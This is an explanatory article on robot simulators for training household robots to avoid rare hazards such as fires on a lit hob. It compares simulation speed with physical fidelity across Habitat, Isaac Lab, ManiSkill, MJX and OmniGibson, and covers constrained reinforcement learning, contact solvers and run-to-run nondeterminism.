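# Simulation speed and physical detail in training robots to avoid rare hazards

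## Simulators, hazards and what it means to learn caution

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move and what the robot's sensors would register. Researchers use simulators to train a robot's policy, which is the function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements. Training in simulation is cheap, and simulated accidents, such as knocking over a pan of boiling water, injure nobody, so simulators are especially useful for dangers that seldom occur. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its simulator of the same name, lists high-speed collisions and hardware malfunctions among the events that are hard to reproduce on real machines. It adds that data from real robots mostly show normal conditions, so a policy that learns only from such data is poorly prepared for abnormal ones.

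Simulators differ in how much physics they compute. Habitat and the GPU-parallel environments of Isaac Lab mostly treat objects as rigid solids and run fast. OmniGibson also computes fluids, cloth, heat and the condition of objects, and runs slowly. A developer with limited computing time must therefore choose whether to simulate many simple accidents or a few detailed ones, and it is not obvious which produces the more careful robot.

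### The tissue box and the hob

A kitchen robot might be told to put a tissue box on the hob. Usually the hob is cold and the instruction is harmless, but occasionally a burner is lit and the same movement can start a fire. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this scene in a benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes. The benchmark separates the task goal, that the box rests on the burner, from the harm condition, that the box rests there while the burner is on.

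Caution here means behaviour that keeps the probability of harm low while the robot still completes the task wherever it safely can. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a robot could avoid causing harm by never moving. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) score agents so that one that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. Chang and colleagues check for inaction with 12 control scenes that ask for similar actions with nothing at risk. One of the systems they tested, OpenVLA, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA caused harm in only 1.1% of hazardous episodes, but it completed none of the control scenes, so its low harm rate reflected inability rather than caution.

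A cautious kitchen robot will put the box on a cold hob but not on a lit one. Its policy has to depend on the state of the burner, so its training has to include some episodes with a cold burner and some with a lit one.

### One step of simulation

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two layers of software. The physics engine computes how bodies move and touch, and the simulation platform adds scenes, sensors, robot models and tasks. Together they advance the simulated world in steps. In the kitchen, one step runs roughly as follows.

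1. The simulator applies the action. The policy has produced a list of numbers, such as target angles for the joints of the arm, and the simulator clips them to the permitted range and passes them through a model of the motors.
2. The engine advances the physics by a short interval, usually in several smaller substeps. It works out forces and contacts, then the new position of the arm, the box and everything they touch.
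3. The simulator updates object states. An object state is a stored property of an object beyond its position, such as temperature, wetness or being switched on. *iGibson 2.0* (2021), for example, keeps a single temperature for each object and moves it towards that of any nearby heat source. Many simulators have almost nothing to do at this point.
4. If the policy uses a camera, the simulator renders an image.
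5. The simulator computes the reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and the cost, a separate number that it reports when something unsafe happens. It also checks whether the episode is over, resets the scene if so, and returns a new observation to the policy.

How often a simulator checks for contacts can determine whether it records an accident. In the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, each step spans about 25 physics substeps, and the default code checked for contacts only at the end of the step. A closing door could hit a kitten and knock it clear before the check, so the collision would go unrecorded. They changed the code to check at every substep.

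Reinforcement learning uses these steps for trial and error. The policy acts for a while and produces a rollout, a stretch of simulated experience collected before the next update. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats a great many times. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for 1 million steps on boards no larger than ten cells by ten. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots with safety limits, used 500 million steps for every training run.

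At that scale, speed becomes a practical concern. Throughput is the number of simulated steps per second of real time, summed over all parallel copies of the environment. GPU-parallel simulation achieves high throughput by running thousands of copies together on one graphics processor, usually with the learning code on the same device. Published figures are not always comparable, because *Isaac Lab* divides the steps by simulation time plus learning time, while other papers time only the simulation.

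Adding physical detail makes a simulator much slower. On a single graphics card, the surgical simulator in *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) runs 2.03 million steps per second for a task that balances a rigid pole on a cart, but only 8,860 for one that pushes a soft object. Simulating 500 million steps would therefore take about four minutes for the pole and nearly sixteen hours for the soft object, not counting time for learning. The pole task is among the simplest in robotics, so this comparison overstates how much softness alone slows the simulator, but the size of the gap explains why developers hesitate to add detail they may not need.

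### Two ways to be unrealistic

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real world's physics. It includes hazard coverage, which is the range of dangerous events the simulator can represent, and dynamics accuracy, which is how closely the motion and contact of the objects it represents match measurements of real ones. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of why simulated and real behaviour differ, traces the mismatch to shortcomings in both. Simulator designers leave out some phenomena, often including heat and the bending of materials, and model others with simplified contact rules or wrong values for friction and mass.

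In a simulated kitchen with only rigid-body physics, objects move and collide but never bend, flow, heat up or break. If the robot sets the tissue box on the lit burner, nothing burns, so no physical event triggers a penalty, even after a billion more steps. Evaluation in the same simulator would not reveal the problem either, because no fire can occur there.

A programmer can fill the gap with a hand-written rule. In Chang and colleagues' simulation, objects have no temperature and flames are purely visual, so they count harm whenever the box rests on a burner that is switched on. This rule works well for this scene, but it covers only what its author thought of. One of the scoring rules in *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, forbids putting a pressurised, flammable aerosol on or near a heat source, and counts a hob that has just been on as a heat source. A simulator that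 stores only whether the burner is on or off cannot distinguish a hob that went off ten seconds ago from one that has been cold all day.

Storing a temperature solves that problem but allows the other kind of error, in which the hazard exists but behaves unrealistically. In OmniGibson, the simulator built for the thousand household activities in *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024), an object near an active heat source warms up and by default catches fire at 300 °C. A fire can therefore start in ways that nobody scripted, for instance when the robot leaves the box beside the burner instead of on it. But the whole box has one temperature, and the paper describes the temperature updates as heuristics. A policy trained there could learn correctly that boxes near burners ignite but learn the wrong distance or delay. Inaccurate friction can cause similar errors. If the simulated worktop grips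 the box more firmly than a real one does, the robot will learn to release it too close to the flame.

These errors also need different fixes. Engineers can measure friction and correct it, or vary it at random during training so that the policy tolerates a range of values. Neither method lets a simulator represent fire if it has no variable for heat. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that each gap needs its own remedy, such as calibration for a delayed command or a better model for a deformation that the simulator leaves out. It also describes an objective gap, in which the simulator's success check passes episodes that would fail in reality. A harm check can fail in the same way, for example by recording the aerosol on the still-hot hob as safe because the check covers only the switch.

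Dynamics errors carry a further risk, because training searches for whatever scores well. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting inaccuracies and odd corner cases of the simulator, and then behave dangerously on hardware. The usual name for the resulting difference in behaviour is the sim-to-real gap. Wong and colleagues write it as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

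where π is the policy and ψ is any score for which higher is better. For the kitchen robot ψ might be the share of lit-hob episodes that end without a fire. Task success alone would be a poor choice, since a policy could keep all its skill at moving boxes on real hardware and lose its caution.

### Cost as a limit

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose that designers state the acceptable amount of harm directly and let the algorithm find the trade-off between reward and harm. They argue against subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each fire. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to accept fires, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing at all. Designers cannot calculate the right value before training.

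The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds a cost and a limit d. The policy should

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, the sums run over an episode, and E denotes the average over episodes. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues cₜ is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

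Many algorithms enforce the limit d with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The algorithm multiplies the cost by λ and subtracts the result from the reward. During training, it raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it, never below zero, while the average cost is below d. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced the benchmark of Ray and colleagues to a wider public, compares this to a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks the collision rate, and the fine rises until the car's collisions fall to that rate.

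Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that ignores cost, with a version that adds a Lagrange multiplier. Across 18 test environments, the multiplier cut the excess over the cost limit to 2.6% of PPO's level, but it also cut the reward to 24% of PPO's. Part of the lost reward could be earned only by driving through hazards, so excessive caution does not explain the whole drop.

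A limit on expected cost can permit a policy that causes harm every time a rare hazard appears. Suppose the hob is lit in one episode out of a thousand and each fire costs 1. A reckless policy that always puts the box on the hob then has an expected cost of 0.001 per episode, so it satisfies any limit of 0.001 or more while burning the box every time the hob is lit. Tomilin and colleagues use d = 25, which is sensible for a robot that brushes against obstacles many times per episode but far too high to be useful here. The designer can set a much smaller limit, light the hob more often in training than it would be lit in real use, or constrain something other than the average. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the expected cost in the worst fraction of outcomes, and over the worst thousandth of episodes the reckless policy's cost is 1.

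The designer must still define what counts as harm. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward, and that a rule such as not hitting humans carries over between tasks. The objection still has some force in simulated training, because a cost function can only use quantities that the simulator tracks.

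### From gridworlds to kitchens

The test worlds for this kind of learning have become more physical. In one of the 2017 gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, a robot crosses an island of square cells and must stay out of the water, with its distance from the nearest water cell as a safety signal. The same paper listed the shift from simulator to reality as a safety problem. In 2019, Safety Gym placed wheeled and four-legged robots among pillars, fragile vases and moving obstacles, although its "hazards" were circles on the floor with no physical substance. *iGibson 2.0* and then *BEHAVIOR-1K* gave household objects temperature, wetness and eventually fire, and *IS-Bench* (2025) turned domestic accidents into explicit principles, such as keeping flammable materials away from burners. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues focused instead on speed and rebuilt tasks like those in Safety Gym for graphics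 processors, with training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. Their safety constraints cover collisions, speed, height, forbidden contacts and boundaries, but their simulations do not model heat.

### Why the choice is open

A fast simulator gives the kitchen robot more encounters with a lit hob, while a detailed one makes each encounter more realistic. Speed matters because a policy that has met the hazard only a handful of times is unlikely to learn to treat it differently from the ordinary case. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that successful transfer does not require an exact copy of reality, provided the policy tolerates the differences. But Wong and colleagues stress that the choice of simulator limits which failures a developer can reproduce at all, and running more simulations does not remove that limit.

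Little evidence is available to settle the matter. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a comparison of seven GPU-parallel simulators, reports that the trade-offs between parallel efficiency, physical fidelity and repeatable execution "remain largely unexamined", because most benchmarks record success rates or learning speed and ignore the underlying engine's properties. Wong and colleagues find that most discussions of simulator choice are either qualitative or limited to comparisons within simulation. Such comparisons can show that a policy keeps the box off a simulated burner, but not how often it would do so in a real kitchen.

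## How fast simulators reach their speed, and what it costs in accuracy

Developers speed up simulators mainly by leaving out physics that the task does not seem to need, or by running thousands of copies of the environment in parallel on one graphics processor (GPU). Habitat 2.0, a household simulator from 2021, uses the first method. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, from the same year, made the second popular, and Isaac Lab, ManiSkill3, Genesis and MJX now work similarly. The two methods reduce accuracy in different places, and the loss is often largest when objects collide, which is when most simulated accidents happen.

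### Leaving things out

Habitat 2.0 simulates a wheeled robot with one arm in furnished apartments. In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) say they prioritized speed over the range of things the simulator can represent. It has rigid objects, hinged doors and sliding drawers, but it doesn't simulate melting, liquids, or soft bodies such as cloth and rope.

The simulator models even rigid-body physics only partially. The robot's base glides over a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where the robot fits, so the simulator never computes the contact between wheels and floor. The simulator also assumes that only the robot pushes things. It skips physics updates for objects far from the robot because, for example, contacts on a fridge shelf don't affect a robot picking up a mug in the living room.

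Szot and colleagues also gained speed by running physics and rendering at the same time. Physics ran on the CPU and rendering on the GPU, and the two took about equally long, so running them in turn left each processor idle while the other worked. The researchers overlapped the two by giving the policy the camera image from one step earlier. They cite earlier work in which a similar delay helped policies transfer to real robots, whose sensors also lag.

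Each step in Habitat 2.0 simulates a thirtieth of a second and consists of four physics substeps and one round of rendering. A single process ran about 1,200 steps per second, and sixteen processes sharing one GPU ran about 8,200, or 273 times real time. Other simulators of the period ran 10 to 400 steps per second. According to Szot and colleagues, this speedup could shorten a six-month experiment to less than two days.

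These figures describe a robot that moves at random in the middle of a living room, away from the furniture. When the robot handled objects near the fridge, throughput fell to 510 steps per second in one process and 1,660 on one GPU. The physics shortcuts also helped much less, which makes sense because they save work on objects that nothing is disturbing. On one GPU, they made the simulation 3.6 times as fast for the randomly moving robot but only 3% faster for the one handling objects. In a single process, the second gain was larger, at 42%. Accidents involve contact, so the lower figures are a better guide for safety training. *Habitat 3.0* (2023), which adds simulated people, gives 1,100 to 2,290 steps per second as the range that users will most often see in training.

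Habitat's household tasks simplify grasping too. If the gripper comes within 15 cm of an object, the object snaps into it and never slides out. Szot and colleagues point out that users can turn snapping off, since the underlying engine supports real grasping. While it is on, the robot cannot drop a glass jar by holding it badly, so training does not reward a careful grip.

### Thousands of copies on one processor

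Meta AI's announcement of its simulator *Habitat 2.0* (2021) listed two remaining bottlenecks: handling synchronised parallel environments and reloading objects whenever an episode restarts. GPU-parallel simulation addresses the first by running all the environments in a single computation.

A CPU has relatively few powerful cores, each able to run its own program. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores, which work best when many of them apply the same instruction to different numbers. Copies of one environment suit this pattern. In Isaac Lab, for example, the joint angles of all the robots sit in one large array, and the same instructions update every row. A developer could advance 4,096 copies of the kitchen together, with the burner lit in some and cold in others.

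Keeping the data on the GPU saves more time. In older systems, the CPU computed the physics, sent the results to the GPU for the neural network, and received the chosen actions back at every step. Isaac Gym removed these transfers by passing the physics results directly to learning code on the same GPU. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of research on robot hands, compares training times for a well-known task, turning a cube in a simulated hand. OpenAI's original training took 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs, while Isaac Gym reproduced it in under an hour on one GPU.

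*Isaac Lab* reports training a robot arm to open a drawer at more than 1.6 million steps per second on eight GPUs, including the time spent on learning. Users can read and change positions and velocities directly on the GPU, but they have to set friction and mass through the CPU. Varying friction at random during training therefore does not get the full benefit of running on the GPU.

ManiSkill3 added two features that matter for household hazards. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it renders camera images for all copies of the simulation in parallel, at up to 30,000 frames per second, and lets each copy contain different objects. One copy can have a cabinet with two drawers and the next a cabinet with five. Without this variety, a policy might practise a hazard thousands of times with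 the same saucepan.

In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) rebuilt Habitat 2.0's household tasks in ManiSkill3, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two methods. They ran both simulators on the same machine, with a robot that carried two cameras and bumped into five movable objects. Habitat peaked at 1,398 steps per second, while the rebuilt version, MS-HAB, reached 4,109 with 1,024 copies running at once. Habitat was much faster per copy, so MS-HAB's advantage came from running more copies.

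MS-HAB also requires the robot to grasp objects properly, so Shukla and colleagues had to add handles to the collision shapes of the kitchen drawers and the fridge. The original shapes had none because a robot with snap-on grasping did not need them. In videos on the *ManiSkill-HAB* website (2025), a policy from an earlier project hovers over a cluttered surface until the object jumps into its gripper, while an MS-HAB policy has to pull a box of crackers out of a sink without hitting the edge, or the box may fall. In this case the faster simulator also covers more hazards, since it can represent a dropped object.

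### Where batching stops helping

Adding copies raises throughput only up to a point, and contacts are one reason. When objects touch, the physics engine must find forces that satisfy the laws of friction and keep the objects from passing through each other. In a stack of plates, the force at each contact depends on the forces at the others, so most engines start with a guess and improve it over many rounds. Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026) say in *ComFree-Sim* that the computing time often grows at least with the square of the number of contacts, which means that doubling the contacts can quadruple the time.

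The usual methods also fit GPUs poorly. A common one, Gauss-Seidel, corrects one contact at a time and uses the updated values for the next. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that GPU versions have to change this procedure. Some correct all contacts at once using values from the previous round, and others correct contacts simultaneously only if they share no object.

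The changing number of contacts is a further problem. MJX, a GPU version of the widely used physics engine MuJoCo, needs arrays of fixed size, so its running time depends on how many contacts could occur rather than how many do. According to Abuelsamen, MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training tasks built on MJX, uses hand-set upper limits on contacts for this reason. In safety training, the limit would have to be high enough for the accident itself, such as a shelf of jars falling, and this would slow every copy of the simulation, including those in which nothing happens.

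*GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, with 50 humanoid robots in a single scene. MuJoCo Warp, another GPU version of MuJoCo, slowed to 1.71 steps per second, while the paper's own engine ran at 1,015 on a CPU. Genesis failed to find a solution with only ten robots. The test favors CPUs, because a single scene gives a GPU no other copies to run in parallel, and the winning engine was built by the researchers who ran the test. Still, it shows that speeds measured in simple scenes are a poor guide to speeds in crowded ones.

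Some researchers are replacing the contact model itself. ComFree-Sim first predicts how objects would move if nothing touched. It then pushes back at each contact in proportion to how far the prediction violates the contact constraints, as a spring with a damper would. It solves each contact with a separate formula, without iteration, so the GPU can process all contacts in parallel. Borse and colleagues measured two to three times the throughput of MuJoCo Warp in scenes with many contacts, with similar physical accuracy. *Lodos* (2026) also uses a new contact model designed for parallel hardware, aimed at objects with detailed, irregular shapes.

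Memory limits how many copies of a scene a simulator can run with camera images. Isaac Lab's most realistic camera ran out of memory with more than 48 cameras on a 96 GB graphics card, although its simpler cameras allow several thousand copies. Tao and colleagues measured 14.1 GB for Isaac Lab and 3.5 GB for ManiSkill3 with 128 copies of one task. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because Isaac Lab traces rays of light and ManiSkill3 uses a method that needs less computation. With ray tracing on, MS-HAB runs at only about 70 steps per second, compared with about 20 for BEHAVIOR-1K. A kitchen robot needs some kind of camera to see whether a burner is lit, so its training will run much slower than the speeds developers report for physics alone.

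Abuelsamen notes that in MuJoCo Playground's own breakdown, updating the policy takes up most of each training step and physics takes only a few percent. Faster physics would therefore hardly shorten such training, and more detailed physics would add little time. If physics takes 5% of the time, doubling its computation time lengthens training by 5%.

Fast training does not require running the physics on a GPU. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the physics on a CPU and the learning on a GPU. With PPO, which has to finish collecting a rollout before it updates the policy, training took about as long as on an all-GPU system: 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 121. With algorithms that can collect and learn at the same time, training was three to ten times faster than on an all-GPU system, where simulation and learning compete for the same processor.

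### Coarser time steps

Developers can also gain speed by computing the physics less often. Isaac Lab's standard task for a walking robot dog uses four physics substeps per action. When Jia, Zhang and colleagues cut this to one, the simulator ran faster, but the policy never reached a competitive reward, even on flat ground. Their own engine did about as well with one substep as Isaac Lab did with four, so the drop in reward depends on the engine as well as the step length.

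Grasping is particularly sensitive to the length of the simulator's time step. Abuelsamen describes an older experiment in which a simulated hand closed around a capsule and researchers looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held it. That time step differed by a factor of 500 across four engines. MuJoCo's developers ran the test, and MuJoCo did best. Whatever the ranking, a robot trained with too long a step may drop a jar because of numerical error and learn to avoid a grip that would have been safe.

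Contact models introduce errors even when time steps are short. MuJoCo lets objects pressed together sink slightly into each other and can apply a force to a sliding object before it touches the surface. PhysX, the engine in Isaac Lab and ManiSkill3, replaces the circular limit on friction with a polygon, so friction is a little stronger in some directions than in others. Abuelsamen finds no study in the survey that reports how far a fingertip sinks into the object it holds, although a successful grasp depends on that contact.

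### Seven simulators and a rolling ball

Published speeds are measured on different hardware and in different test scenes, and only some include learning time. Isaac Gym's 150,000 steps per second for a robot hand comes from one GPU, while Isaac Lab's 900,000 for a similar task comes from eight. ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking* leaves reward and evaluation functions out of its timings, and in safety training these would include the check for harm. The robot arm speed in Genesis's launch announcement was measured in a static setting. *GPUSimBench* avoids some of these problems by running seven simulators on the same computer, with one consumer graphics card, and it also compares their results with a physical experiment.

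The benchmark measures throughput as

FPS = (N_env × N_step) / T_step

where N_env is the number of copies, N_step is the number of timed steps in each copy, and T_step is the time that all of these steps take. The clock covers physics only. Each simulator ran 1,000 steps of a hundredth of a second, after 100 steps of warm-up, and the researchers repeated every test ten times.

They measured speed in two scenes. In one, a 3 × 3 × 3 block of cubes falls to the ground. In the other, a robot arm moves towards random positions. For each simulator, they increased the number of copies of the scene to the most it could run and recorded the throughput at that point.

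The test of accuracy uses a collision. A steel ball weighing 178 g rolls down a 20-degree ramp into a block of 27 small wooden cubes. The researchers built this setup, measured the friction and bounciness of the materials in a laboratory, ran 16 real trials, and recorded where every cube lay after five seconds. They then simulated 16 copies and compared the two sets of 432 positions by earth mover's distance:

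W = min over π of (1/432) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(sim) − x_π(i)(real)‖

Here π pairs each simulated cube with a different real one. The formula uses the pairing with the smallest total distance and gives the average distance within a pair. A result of 5 cm means the simulated cubes would have to move 5 cm on average to match the real pattern.

| Simulator | Cubes, steps per second | Arm, steps per second | Distance from real cubes (cm) | Difference between copies (cm) | Difference between runs (cm) |
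|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 22,000 | 11.1 million | 4.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 472,000 | 1.85 million | 5.40 | 4.21 | 0 |
| Madrona | 481,000 | not supported | 211.60 | 32.53 | 11.47 |
| ManiSkill | 74,000 | 149,000 | 2.52 | 4.76 | 0 |
| MJX | 5,300 | 1.91 million | 3.97 | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 166,000 | 3.54 million | 4.23 | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 30 | 135,000 | 3.38 | 0 | 1.39 |

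No simulator is fastest at everything. Genesis is by far the fastest with the arm, at about 11 million steps per second, but it runs about 500 times slower with the cubes. The physics for a training run of 500 million steps would take 45 seconds with the arm and more than six hours with the cubes. MJX could run 524,288 copies of the arm but only 512 of the cubes. This is consistent with how MJX must reserve memory for every possible contact, since 27 cubes form 351 pairs that might touch.

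Simulators that run at similar speeds can also differ widely in accuracy. Isaac Lab and Madrona are almost equally fast on the cubes, but Isaac Lab's cubes end up 5.4 cm from the real pattern and Madrona's end up 212 cm from it, on a test where the real cubes sat on a board only 60 cm wide. *GPUSimBench* traces the error to friction in Madrona's solver, which does not reliably slow the sliding cubes, at least in this setup. A robot trained there might learn that anything it nudges will slide off the worktop.

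ManiSkill comes closest to reality, with an error of 2.5 cm. Isaac Lab uses the same physics engine but has twice the error, so accuracy also depends on versions and settings. Abuelsamen notes that an experiment in Isaac Lab may now run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo, and recommends that papers state the physics backend and the solver as well as the simulator.

The smaller differences in the table call for some caution. In Genesis and MJX, all 16 copies gave the same result, so the benchmark compares a single simulated outcome with 16 real ones that vary. Even a simulator with perfect physics would score above zero in that comparison. The benchmark does not report how much the real trials differ from one another, which would show how much of the distance is unavoidable. Accuracy was also measured with 16 copies and speed with hundreds or many thousands, so the table cannot show whether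 accuracy falls as copies are added.

The benchmark is also narrow. It tests one collision on one computer and leaves out fluids, soft bodies and rendering. It can show which simulator is likely to predict correctly where a knocked-over jar will land, but not which would correctly predict how hot oil spills from the jar.

### Why identical copies diverge

The researchers gave every copy the same starting state, fixed the random seeds and switched off all deliberate variation. The copies still ended differently in four of the seven simulators, and in three of them a repeated run gave a different overall result (last two columns of the table).

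Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In the single-precision format common on GPUs, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. On a GPU, several threads may add contact forces to the same total, and the order can depend on which thread finishes first.

The resulting errors are tiny, but collisions magnify them. A tiny error can determine whether a cube's corner catches its neighbour, which changes where the cube goes. *PhysLDM* (2026), a paper on simulating soft objects, describes the same pattern on a GPU simulator, where a very small difference between runs grew after the object hit the ground.

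Contact solvers add to the effect. An iterative solver usually stops when the remaining error is small enough. A rounding difference can cause it to run one more iteration or change which contacts it treats as active, so it computes slightly different forces. *GPUSimBench* suggests that this is a main source of the differences between runs.

In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies differ by more than 4 cm within a run, but repeated runs agree to the last digit reported. Random timing alone would not explain this. The order of operations is probably the same each time and depends on something fixed, such as a copy's place in the batch.

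### Reproducing a rare accident

A developer investigating a simulated accident may be unable to reproduce it. Suppose the robot brushes against a jar in one of 4,096 simulated kitchens, and the jar rocks and falls onto a lit burner. If the developer saves the starting state and the robot's actions and replays them with only one kitchen running, the jar might rock but stay upright.

In Isaac Lab, repeating the whole run with the same settings should reproduce the accident, if the benchmark's result for 16 copies holds for thousands. In MuJoCo Warp, even repeating the whole run may not reproduce it. MJX and Genesis gave identical results across copies and runs, and *GPUSimBench* recommends them for work that needs reproducibility. But MJX was among the slowest simulators with the cubes, so reproducibility may mean much lower throughput in scenes full of loose objects.

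A developer who stays with a less repeatable simulator can save the complete state shortly before the accident, so that errors have less time to grow. The developer can also replay the moment many times and count how often the jar falls. If it falls in 3 replays out of 100, the robot's movement usually avoids the accident, but only narrowly, and a single replay would probably have made it look safe. The count is only a rough guide to the real risk, because rounding errors may not disturb the jar the way real bumps and vibrations do.

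The same problem affects comparisons between policies. If an accident happens in one episode out of a thousand, 4,096 episodes will contain about four accidents, but the count will often be two or six by chance. Researchers can normally reduce this noise by testing both policies from the same starting states with the same random seeds. This works less well when identical copies diverge, so researchers need more episodes to tell whether a change made the robot safer.

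Better arithmetic can remove part of the problem. *On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that adds numbers in a fixed-point format, so the order of addition does not affect the result. In a test on sums from a particle simulation, the method's largest error was about a seventh of the largest error in the best of eight ordinary GPU runs, which shows that repeatable sums do not have to be less accurate.

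## What OmniGibson computes and why it is slow

The simulators compared so far are fast partly because they leave out fluids, cloth and heat. OmniGibson includes all three because its tasks need them. To choose those tasks, its developers, Li and colleagues, asked 1,461 people which of about 2,000 everyday activities they would like a robot to do. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top. The developers combined the 909 most wanted activities with 91 from an earlier benchmark to make BEHAVIOR-1K. More than half of the 1,000 activities involve fluids, cloth or other soft materials, and by the developers' count Habitat 2.0 could support only 23% of the 1,000.

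OmniGibson can run slower than real time with every feature on. Some of its features require solving equations of motion, which takes a lot of computation. Others only update stored numbers, and a fast simulator could adopt those without slowing down much.

### What happens in one step

OmniGibson runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which supplies the physics engine PhysX 5 and the renderer. In each step, the software does the following.

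1. PhysX moves the rigid bodies, such as the robot's arm, the pots and the cupboard doors, and computes their contacts.
2. PhysX moves the particles that make up water, oil and other fluids.
3. PhysX bends and drapes the cloth, which OmniGibson also builds from particles.
4. OmniGibson updates the object states, including temperature and dirt.
5. OmniGibson checks its transition rules, which replace some objects with others, for example dough with a pie.
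6. The renderer produces the camera images.

Simulating a fluid takes much more computation than tracking a stored state such as a pan's temperature, which is one number. NVIDIA's *Particles* explains that the engine uses position-based dynamics, which predicts where each particle would go on its own, then shifts the particles until they satisfy a set of constraints. For water, one constraint keeps the density roughly constant, so the solver must compare each particle with those around it. An example in NVIDIA's *Particle System* allows up to 96 neighbours per particle. Water modelled as 10,000 particles could therefore require close to a million comparisons per pass, and the solver makes several passes.

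Even the particle physics omits some interactions. According to the BEHAVIOR documentation, grains such as rice and pepper collide with rigid objects but not with cloth or with one another, so spilled rice cannot form a heap. In a 2024 presentation, Li and colleagues listed collisions between different fluids as an open problem, which would matter for simulating water thrown on burning oil.

BEHAVIOR's *Object States* lists 34 states. Many describe geometry, such as whether one object is on top of another, and the simulator computes these only when queried. It must update temperature and a few others at every step. To save time, OmniGibson tracks each state only for the categories of object that need it, so an apple has a temperature but a table probably does not.

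### How a pot becomes hot

Suppose the kitchen robot puts a pot on the hob and turns on the burner. The simulator's code, published in BEHAVIOR's *temperature* and *heat_source_or_sink*, heats the pot as follows.

1. The robot's gripper touches a virtual button on the hob, and the hob's stored state changes from off to on.
2. The simulator checks whether the burner meets its conditions for giving off heat. A hob only has to be on, while other appliances may also have to be closed.
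3. It measures the distance from the heating element to the pot. If the distance is below a threshold, the pot receives heat. For an oven, the test is whether the object is inside.
4. It raises the pot's temperature by a fixed fraction of the difference between burner and pot per second, and lets the pot cool towards room temperature.
5. It compares the new temperature with a list of thresholds. By default an object counts as heated above 75 °C, and the renderer then adds steam.

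In symbols, the temperature T of the pot changes at roughly

dT/dt = h (T_source − T) − c (T − T_room)

where h is the heating rate of the burner and c is the rate of cooling. If the burner were at 200 °C with h = 0.04 per second, a pot that started at 20 °C would reach 75 °C in about nine seconds, ignoring cooling.

This rule does not include the pot's mass, material or contents, so a full iron pot heats as fast as an empty tin. Only objects marked as heat sources warm their surroundings. An ordinary pot is not one, so a hot pot taken off the hob could stand on a plastic tray without warming it. But an object that catches fire becomes a heat source from the next step on, and the simulator holds it at its fire temperature until something cools it below its ignition point. Fire can therefore spread from object to object.

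PhysX supplies only the pot's position. The rest is arithmetic on stored numbers, which the current code runs on the GPU for all copies of the scene at once. A thousand kitchens, each with four burners and fifty objects, would need 200,000 distance checks per step, which is a small workload for a modern GPU.

### How a cloth becomes soaked

Wetting a cloth requires more physics calculations. Once the robot turns on the tap, OmniGibson creates new water particles at the spout in every step. PhysX computes how they fall, splash off the sink and run down the cloth, and how the cloth bends in the robot's gripper.

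OmniGibson then uses a rule to handle absorption. It treats the cloth as a particle remover, an object that absorbs certain particles on contact. It deletes each water particle the cloth absorbs and adds one to a counter. Under the default in the paper by Li and colleagues, a cloth counts as soaked once the counter passes 50, and its texture changes to look wet. The simulator keeps one count per liquid for the whole cloth, so it cannot represent a cloth that is wet at one end and dry at the other.

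The robot can now wipe a dirty table. The dirt is also made of particles, but these have no physical substance. They stick to the table until a suitable tool touches them, and the table counts as dirty while more than 50 remain.

### Physics and bookkeeping

The same division of labour runs through most household events in OmniGibson.

| Event | Solved as physics | Handled by a rule |
|---|---|---|
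| A pot heats on the hob | Position and contacts of the pot | Burner state, heat transfer, steam |
| A cloth soaks up water | Falling water, bending cloth | Creating water, absorbing it, counting it |
| A knife cuts an apple | Force of the blade on the apple | Replacing the apple with two halves |
| A glass breaks | Force of the impact | Replacing the glass with pieces |
| Dough bakes in an oven | Position of the dough | Heating, replacing the dough with a pie |

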